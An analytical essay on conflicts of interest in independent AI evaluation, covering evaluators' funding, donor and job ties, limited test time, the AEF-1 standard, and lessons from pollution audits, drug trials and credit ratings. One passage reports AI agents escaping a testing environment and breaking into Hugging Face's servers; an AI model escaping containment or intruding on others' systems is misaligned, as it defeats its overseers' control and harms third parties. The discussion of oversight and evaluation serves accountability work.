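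Epoch AI is funded by donations and paid work. *Our funding* lists engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit mainly on its public research. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. *Our funding* doesn't give the value of these contracts, so readers can't tell how much income Epoch would lose if a developer stopped hiring it.

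Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that gains on these investments would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. One favourable benchmark result is unlikely to affect a diversified portfolio much. Still, Epoch could avoid this conflict of interest by buying other stocks, whereas it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's help.

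A developer can also invest in a specialist firm. OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, a startup that develops defences against AI-enabled biological threats and works with frontier developers, according to Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised the startup. If Red Queen Bio published a test of an OpenAI model, it would be judging the work of one of its investors.

### Donors who also invest in AI

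Evaluators that refuse developers' money usually depend on donors, some of whom have invested in developers. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, roughly 96% of all the donations for which Epoch publishes an amount. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025.

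Personal ties can also link an evaluator's funder to a developer. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluator METR began as a team. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei.

These ties could influence evaluators in different directions. A donor with Anthropic shares gains if Anthropic's models look good, but many of the same donors fund evaluators because they fear that AI could be catastrophic. An evaluator that wanted to please such a donor might publish alarming findings about AI in general and still treat Anthropic a little more gently than OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Tallinn or Coefficient Giving has asked Epoch to do either. Outsiders can check whether Epoch's benchmark scores favor Anthropic, at least for released models,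 by having someone with different funders run the same tests.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, considers financial and career ties to developers a problem for most of the field. He mapped the connections of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations and found a common pattern. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk.

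He then applies a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about every conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". To help readers answer, he asks them to imagine that the companies are BP and Shell, the charity is called "Carboniferous Giving", and the evaluators are called "Cleaner Futures".

Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees of developers have sold theirs. He answers that he is concerned with the structure and whether the public can trust it, whatever the individuals intend. The point about donors is partly right, since someone who has given shares to charity no longer gets richer when the price rises. But the charity then has more to give to evaluators, so evaluators still have an interest in the share price.

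Bak-Coleman's criticism is weaker where it treats a tie to an effective altruism charity much like a tie to a developer, because a charity worried about AI risk may prefer a harsh report. He also built his map with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report mistakes, so individual links need checking. He doesn't identify any finding that an evaluator changed to suit a donor. His argument is about whether the public has good reason to trust these organisations, which matters even if all their reports are accurate.

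### Shares, jobs and friendships

Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of its evaluations of that company. This rule deals with shares, but the prospect of a job can matter more. Suppose a researcher owns $1 million of a developer's shares and loses $10,000 when her critical report lowers the price by 1%. If the report also reduces her chance of a job at the developer by five percentage points, and the job would pay $400,000 a year more than her current one, her expected loss is $20,000 for each year she would have worked there. Selling her shares before writing the report would prevent only the $10,000 loss.

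These figures are invented, but the gap in pay is real. Barnes wrote that METR's recruiting is limited partly by how much money it can raise, because AI companies offer so much more.

People also move from developers to evaluators. Bak-Coleman's main example is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then worked at a research centre and a charity before co-founding Guidelight, one of the organisations on the map. A former employee may feel loyal to a developer or resent it, so we can't tell from Hedley's career alone which way his judgement would lean. Another example, Rajiv Dattani, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser at Transluce. This tie between two evaluators makes their agreement slightly weaker evidence than if they were unconnected.

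The usual defence of these ties is that few people have the necessary expertise. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people who know enough to do the work have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

The need for expertise is a good reason to hire former employees of developers, but it doesn't justify every tie. An expert can sell shares without losing any knowledge, and an evaluator can rent an office away from developers' staff. METR disclosed in one report that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI developers, and that some of the people directly involved in the evaluation had "close personal relationships with AI company staff". Its policy is to weigh the skills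 it needs against the potential bias.

Some people in the field think that friends and colleagues influence a researcher's judgement far more than owning shares does. If that's true, rules about shareholdings address the smaller problem, and evaluators and developers working in the same office deserves more attention than it gets. Such contact would also be hard to regulate, because evaluators learn a lot from informal conversations with people who build the models. Anka Reuel of Stanford suggests that academics, government agencies and civil society groups could do some of the testing. Many of them would have fewer ties to developers, though they would still need access to the models.

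### Why the next test affects this one

A developer that can refuse the next test has leverage over the evaluator running the current one, even if it never makes a threat. Suppose an evaluator hopes to test a developer's next ten models, and publishing a harsh report would lower the evaluator's chance of being invited to test each one from 90% to 70%. The evaluator would lose two tests on average. The developer would lose much less, since it could invite another evaluator or rely on its own staff.

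An evaluator could also still be invited to run tests but lose the better access that OpenAI has given some testers, such as models with fewer safeguards, which would make its tests worse. As one interviewee put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), companies share their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side".

The clearest evidence that this matters comes from METR itself. In a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR says that its need for good working relationships with companies affected both the design of the exercise and some of its decisions along the way:

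- Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each have withdrawn silently before approving any confidential information for the report.
- METR objected to a company's redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

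Because a company could leave without disclosure, readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. The omitted claims are harder to judge. Any careful author leaves out claims that are both weakly supported and irrelevant, but if METR was stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, the report would be too favourable even if each omission was reasonable. For example, if there were ten borderline claims of each kind and METR dropped six unflattering ones and two flattering ones, twice as many flattering claims as unflattering ones would remain. METR doesn't say how it treated flattering claims. It stands by its conclusions, and the omissions it describes wouldn't have changed them.

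METR deserves credit for publishing this, and its terms with developers have improved. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. In the 2026 exercise, the companies had the right to approve only the confidential information about themselves, not the report as a whole.

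Critical reports don't seem to have ended anyone's access so far. SecureBio criticised GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and OpenAI still invited it to test GPT-5.6 Sol and then Astra. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), yet METR published its view that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. These cases suggest that developers tolerate at least some criticism, but outsiders might not hear about an evaluator that softened its report or was not invited back.

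### Four days with Astra

The most visible result of this imbalance is that evaluators get little time. SecureBio got four business days with Astra instead of the agreed five, and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. They may need part of that time to find staff and prepare their software.

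A short test mostly helps a developer that wants to find few dangers. Suppose an expert team has the same chance each day of finding a way around a model's safeguards, and needs ten working days on average. Its chance of succeeding within *t* days is approximately

1 − e^(−*t*/10)

This gives 33% after four days and 86% after 20. A team that finds nothing in four days has therefore learned much less than one that finds nothing in 20, but a reader who sees only "no bypass found" may treat the two results as equal.

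Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to leave little time for testing. They want to release a model before their rivals do, and they may still be changing it in the last weeks, so an earlier test might examine the wrong version. Nothing public shows that OpenAI shortened SecureBio's test to prevent a bad result. But a developer that needed the evaluator's approval would allow enough time for the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

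### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on developers' employees to answer their questions. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat.

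METR published its findings at the end of August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company. Two of the three had worked for evaluators, Korbak at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

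Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property. He denies leaking it. The three researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints the company's 9 October statement in full. In it, OpenAI said that the breach went beyond what the letter described, that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. It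 declined to discuss individual cases.

The two accounts overlap. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter also said that the dismissals concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation. The accounts differ on whether the researchers shared anything they shouldn't have, and whether that was OpenAI's true reason for dismissing them. OpenAI could be right about a serious breach and still have handled the dismissals badly. Outsiders can't settle these questions without the investigation's findings.

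METR's report on the Hugging Face incident was already public, so the dismissals can't have softened it. But they could affect the next investigation, whichever account is true. An employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over how he talked to METR, but doesn't hear what he did wrong, has a reason to tell METR less. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the episode to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it named four the following month.

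## What other industries show about examiners paid by the examined

In many industries, the company under examination chooses and pays its examiner, an arrangement called "auditee pays". In some of these industries, researchers can compare the verdicts that examiners with and without a financial tie reach on the same thing. AI evaluation so far doesn't allow this comparison.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

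Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and boiler emissions, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor.

The rules were strict. An audit firm couldn't examine the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making readings up.

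Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's regulator over two years. Of 473 plants, a random draw put 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
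- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules. The approximate results, calculated from the study's estimates, were:

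| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors had tended to report figures just below the limit. For one air pollutant, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% of readings in that range, and 59% above the limit.

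Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

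The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on them. An honest AI evaluation may achieve less if the developer alone decides how to respond.

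We can't tell from the experiment which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of only about 30 each. Accuracy pay may have helped, since when it began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. But at about the same time, auditors also saw how the formula scored their first-year readings, which may have made them more careful.

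Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform probably depend on each other. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could take the higher pay without doing more work, and with checks alone, plants could still look for a lenient auditor. An AI scheme that copied only the common fund would rely on an arrangement the experiment never tested.

### Drug trials funded by manufacturers

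Drug companies often pay for the trials of their own products. This arrangement is closer to a developer testing its own model than to an outside evaluator accepting a fee, so evidence from drug trials applies most directly to the tables of results that developers publish when they launch a model.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

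Standard checks for poor methods didn't explain the difference. The company-funded studies did about as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding. However, their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. An AI developer could likewise publish accurate scores under a headline that the scores don't quite support.

These ratios don't prove that funding biased the studies, because companies may pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. The same limitation applies to newer figures in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, where 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding.

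Trials that compare two companies' drugs are more revealing, since each drug can't be better than the other. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined company-funded trials of newer antipsychotics, the drugs used to treat schizophrenia. Two doctors read the summaries of 30 trials with the drug names and doses hidden, and judged which drug came out ahead. They picked the sponsor's drug in 27. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid for them.

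Some of the sponsors' wins were probably deserved. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, which combined 78 studies, found that olanzapine worked better than risperidone, and risperidone better than quetiapine. But it also found that olanzapine worked better than quetiapine, so the sponsors' results can't all have been right.

Heres and colleagues then looked for choices in the trials that could have helped the sponsor. Many of them resemble choices in AI tests:

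| Choice in a drug trial | Similar choice in an AI test |
|---|---|
| Allowing up to 12 mg a day of a rival's risperidone, when 4–8 mg works best and more adds side effects | Running a rival's model in a harness that doesn't suit it |
| Capping a rival's olanzapine at 15 mg a day, when 20 mg is the most effective dose | Giving a rival's model too small a computing budget |
| Failing to exclude patients whom the older drug has already failed to help | Keeping the questions that an older model got wrong |
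| Declaring a drug "not inferior" on a threshold of just over 60% of its rival's effect | Declaring a new model as safe as the last one after a test too small to tell them apart |
| Mentioning unfavourable results in one sentence at the end | Leaving a benchmark off the launch page |

A researcher could defend several of these choices, such as taking doses from the manufacturer's package insert, as many trials did. Heres and colleagues thought most of the problems were subtle and not deliberate attempts to mislead, and they had no proof that any particular choice had changed a result. They suggested, among other things, asking the rival company what dose of its drug to use. The AI equivalent is letting each developer tune the harness for its own model.

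*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) better estimates the effect of sponsorship by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs with different funders. The antidepressant Effexor, for instance, did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its own manufacturer was involved.

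Oostrom also found that companies tend to test their drugs against weaker rivals. The 49% figure excludes any advantage from this, because it comes from comparing trials with the same rival. Similarly, a table of scores published at a model's launch would be misleading if it omitted the strongest competing model, even if every score in it were fair.

Heres and colleagues worried about the trials' doses and patients, but in Oostrom's data, differences in dose, trial length, patients' age and other recorded features explained only about 4% of the effect. The margin of error extends to 45%. Most of Oostrom's trials tested antidepressants, so the share may be different for antipsychotics.

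Selective publication seems to have mattered much more. Companies' trials were more likely to be published if the company's drug did well, and this pattern was weaker for other trials. Adding the unpublished trials that Oostrom could find reduced the effect of sponsorship by 20%. If four trials took place for every one in the data, the reduction would be about 90%. The 90% figure is a rough estimate because nobody knows what the missing trials found.

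The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring companies to register trials before enrolling patients. Other transparency rules were introduced in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

This evidence suggests that unpublished AI tests, such as tests of private variants on Chatbot Arena, are at least as worrying as unfair test conditions. But conditions may matter more in AI than in medicine. A drug trial that strays far outside the recommended dose range is easy to criticise, whereas AI harnesses have no such range. Changing the harness moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 30 points.

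### Credit ratings and the reforms after Enron

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created complex debt securities usually chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Investors and regulators relied on the ratings.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how payment by borrowers affected credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers appeared to have more business at stake. Any difference in the agencies' methods wouldn't obviously produce that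 pattern by itself.

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required borrowers to pay upfront. That makes it harder for a borrower to withhold the fee after hearing an unwelcome rating, but the borrower can still choose a different agency next time.

Writers on AI evaluation more often cite Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a warning. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company, and they say the auditor ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron shows how bad the consequences can be, but working out how often consulting fees corrupt an audit would also require counting the auditors who earned similar fees and did their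 job properly.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made three main changes to auditing:

- It restricted the consulting and other services that auditors could sell to companies they audit.
- It required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to someone else after five years.
- It created an oversight board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them.

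The company still pays its auditor, and it can keep the same audit firm indefinitely as long as the partner leading the audit changes. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change firms, but Congress didn't require it.

The effect of these reforms is hard to measure. They came as a package, as in Gujarat, but unlike in Gujarat, no randomly chosen half of the companies stayed under the old rules for comparison. The absence of another Enron wouldn't show that the reforms worked, because collapses on that scale were already rare. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Their judgement was about the design of the reforms, so audits could still have improved under the new oversight board.

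A limit on consulting would apply most clearly to an AI evaluator like Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic, but it would not affect an evaluator whose only income from a developer is the testing fee.

Inspectors paid by the businesses they inspect can still have a good reason to find faults if their employer also insures against accidents. Koivula and Tlaie describe how German business owners responded to a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 by founding an association that both inspected and insured steam boilers, so it had to pay if a boiler it had inspected exploded. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies.

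### Bias that auditors don't notice

Arthur Andersen and the Gujarat auditors apparently knew what they were doing. The US accounting profession's code of ethics, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), requires auditors to have integrity and avoid conflicts of interest. The profession accepts that auditors face pressure but maintains that they can be independent enough for people to rely on their work.

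Psychologists have questioned whether integrity is enough to keep an auditor's judgment independent. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a theory they call "moral seduction". An honest auditor could therefore sign a misleading report and believe it.

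Experiments support part of this theory. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that people's judgements shifted when they were affiliated with someone who had a stake in the answer, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they were saying. Because these were experiments and not real audits, they are better evidence that the bias exists than of its size in professional work.

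Disclosure may not help much with this kind of bias. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in a 2002 article, summarised by Management And Accounting Web, that investors can't accurately allow for a conflict of interest when they learn about it, and that disclosing it could make the auditor more biased. They also thought stricter accounting standards would achieve little, because a little ambiguity is enough to bias judgements.

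AI evaluation often involves ambiguous cases. Suppose 100 transcripts include five clear cases of deception and 20 borderline ones. A neutral evaluator might count ten of the borderline cases, for a deception rate of 15%. An evaluator who wants the developer to invite her back might count only seven, for a rate of 12%. A second expert might not call any single verdict wrong, but the reported rate would be a fifth lower.

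If leniency in AI evaluation is mostly of this kind, the Gujarat results may overstate what the same remedies would achieve. Repeat measurements and pay for accuracy work well on an examiner who is inventing numbers, because he can stop, but they may work less well on one who already thinks she is being accurate. Random assignment and a common fund look more promising because they weaken the examiner's tie to the developer. It would also help to have someone with no such tie read the borderline transcripts.

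### How AI evaluation differs

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and hundreds of plants for them to audit. Frontier AI has a few dozen evaluators worldwide and a handful of developers. If two evaluators can run a biology test, random assignment will still give the developer its preferred evaluator half of the time.

The small number of AI developers may be a bigger problem than the fees they pay evaluators. An auditor in Gujarat who upset one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, but an AI evaluator that upsets one developer may lose a large part of its access to frontier models. If a common fund paid the evaluators instead, they would still depend on developers for that access.

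Random checks also catch less when there are few reports to check. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who files 20 false ones has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of having at least one checked, while an evaluator that files three false ones has a 49% chance. With so few reports, though, someone could check them all.

A small market can also encourage honesty, because each examiner has more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States haven't kept reporting reliable without a regulator.

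AI systems also change faster than factories or drugs. Prozac is the same molecule it was in the 1980s, so an old trial of it is still useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends reviewing a finding whenever the developer updates the model. In Gujarat, the typical repeat measurement under the new rules took place ten days after the original, which could be too late for an AI product. But in one respect AI tests could be easier to check than measurements of factory emissions, if developers allowed it, because a developer can keep an exact copy of an old model for someone else to test, while nobody can go back and measure a factory's past emissions.

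AI evaluation often has no agreed correct measurement, which is the hardest difference to overcome. In Gujarat, the auditor and the engineer used the same equipment and procedures to measure the air pollutant described above, and the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Drug trials have standard scales for depression and schizophrenia. AI evaluators have no similar standard for how hard to search for a way around a model's safeguards, or for how many failures are too many.

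Without such a standard, a check can punish honest work. If two equally skilled and honest teams each have a 33% chance of getting around a model's safeguards in four days, there is a 0.67 × 0.33 ≈ 22% chance that the first team fails and the second succeeds. A rule like Gujarat's would cut the first team's pay for being unlucky. It would work better for a test with fixed questions, settings and answers, where a large gap between two runs of the same model would justify suspecting a mistake or dishonesty.

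## The rules evaluators set for themselves

Readers who can't repeat an AI evaluation need to know how the evaluator worked and what ties it had to the developer. AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, sets minimum requirements for both. Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves. SecureBio co-developed them, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions a contribution from METR's staff.

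### What AEF-1 forbids and what it only asks evaluators to disclose

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. The first three rows of this table come from clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes or describes. The other rows come from SecureBio's account of how it meets the standard, so they may be stricter than AEF-1.

| Subject | Rule or practice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
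| Control of the evaluator | The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Forbids |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including a competitor's equity stake in it | Requires disclosure |
| Staff with two jobs | The evaluator must state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor | Requires disclosure |
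| Access and time | SecureBio reports which model versions it had and for how long, and warns readers if its access was inadequate | Discloses |
| Analysis | SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the interpretation and wording of its reports | Forbids control by the developer |
| Methods and results | SecureBio reports which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, and the results | Discloses |
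| Redaction | Developers can have confidential business information removed, but not poor results. SecureBio states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions | Forbids some redactions and discloses the effect of others |

The prohibitions mostly restrict the developer. The evaluator mainly has to disclose its own ties, so an evaluator with several conflicts of interest could apparently comply by listing them all. Similarly, an evaluator that gets far less than AEF-1's 20 business days of access, as SecureBio did with Astra, can still publish and state the limit.

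### One completed disclosure

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, shows what readers get in practice. The answers below combine METR's disclosures with press accounts:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How long did METR have? | From 12 August to 29 October |
| What could it examine? | Data on training and computing, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff |
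| Did Anthropic pay? | No, but developers give METR free access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research |
| Did any evaluator also work for Anthropic or a direct competitor? | No, but one was in talks with Anthropic about a job |
| Could Anthropic redact the report? | Yes, it could remove any non-public information |
| Did it do so? | Yes, it removed much of the evidence METR found most informative |

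The entry about the job comes from Bak-Coleman, who cites the disclosures section of METR's report. METR therefore disclosed a conflict of interest that the checklist question didn't cover. To judge how much it matters, readers would need to know how far the talks had gone and which parts of the assessment the person involved worked on.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first article on AI evaluators by pointing him to AEF-1. He published his criticisms of AEF-1 on 3 December 2026. His main complaint is that its questions omit conflicts of interest that people in other fields are routinely asked about, even though the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is only about a page long.

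The employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor while they work on the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, has just finished a consulting contract for it or has a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. *PNAS*, a scientific journal, asks authors about interests from the 48 months before submission.

Bak-Coleman found examples at two early adopters of AEF-1. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card, then later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of the same model. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. His recent job there doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. The checklist doesn't cover former jobs, which is the gap Bak-Coleman criticizes.

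He is right about the question, but AEF-1 also has a general clause requiring evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A job offer from the developer would surely count. An evaluator that hid one would break the standard even if it answered every question on the checklist truthfully. The general clause is less useful for a consulting job that ended two years ago, because the evaluator decides whether the job is still relevant. Asking about a fixed period would remove that discretion and add very little work.

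Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer under test, but not its competitors, from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic, for example, as long as the evaluator disclosed any equity stake OpenAI held. As a real case, he cites Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow Goodfire to do the assessment. This seems reasonable for a small investment, which gives Anthropic no control over Goodfire's work. Full control by a competitor is different, and adding "or its competitors" to the ban would prohibit it.

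The gaps on family and donors are similar. By Bak-Coleman's reading, none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal any of Andy's conflicts in the hypothetical about his sister's AI company. The general clause would cover the sister's company, since nobody could seriously call it irrelevant. Donors' investments are harder to cover because an evaluator may not know what its donors own. It could ask donors who provide more than, say, a tenth of its income what they own.

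Ties to friends and former colleagues are the hardest to handle through disclosure, because almost everyone in such a small field would have some to list. A general statement, like METR's admission of close personal relationships with developers' staff, at least alerts readers to them.

A longer checklist can't stop developers from withholding future access or threatening legal action, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes as another risk for researchers who probe their models. An evaluator could disclose that it hopes to be invited back, but almost every evaluator hopes for that, so the disclosure wouldn't help readers judge a particular report. Developers would have to give up some of their power over evaluators, for instance by guaranteeing an evaluator access to their next few models whatever it finds.

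In its open letter of September 2026, the Forum calls for conditions like those in AEF-1 to be standardised further and enforced, and accepts that much more work is necessary.

### What disclosure can and can't do

Disclosure helps readers decide which findings to doubt. If an evaluator hopes for a job at Anthropic, readers should be more sceptical of that person's reassuring findings about the company than of their criticisms. Disclosure can also prevent some conflicts, because a manager who would have to report that a colleague is discussing a job with the company may give the evaluation to someone else.

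Disclosing a tie to a developer doesn't tell readers how much it changed the result, and may not make the evaluator any more objective. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, they go further by letting an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could let someone who is negotiating a job with the developer explain technical details, while colleagues write the conclusions.

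It also isn't always obvious which findings a conflict of interest favors. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is worrying for safety, but investors may well have welcomed it shortly before the company's stock market debut. The finding is therefore weak evidence of METR's willingness to displease Anthropic, and METR's direct criticisms of the company are better evidence.

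### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models, and METR has reviewed parts of them. METR (2026) found in May that one section of the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and lack of detail. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

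On 20 October, METR reviewed what Anthropic said in its August report about misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing and reviewed what the August report said about it. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

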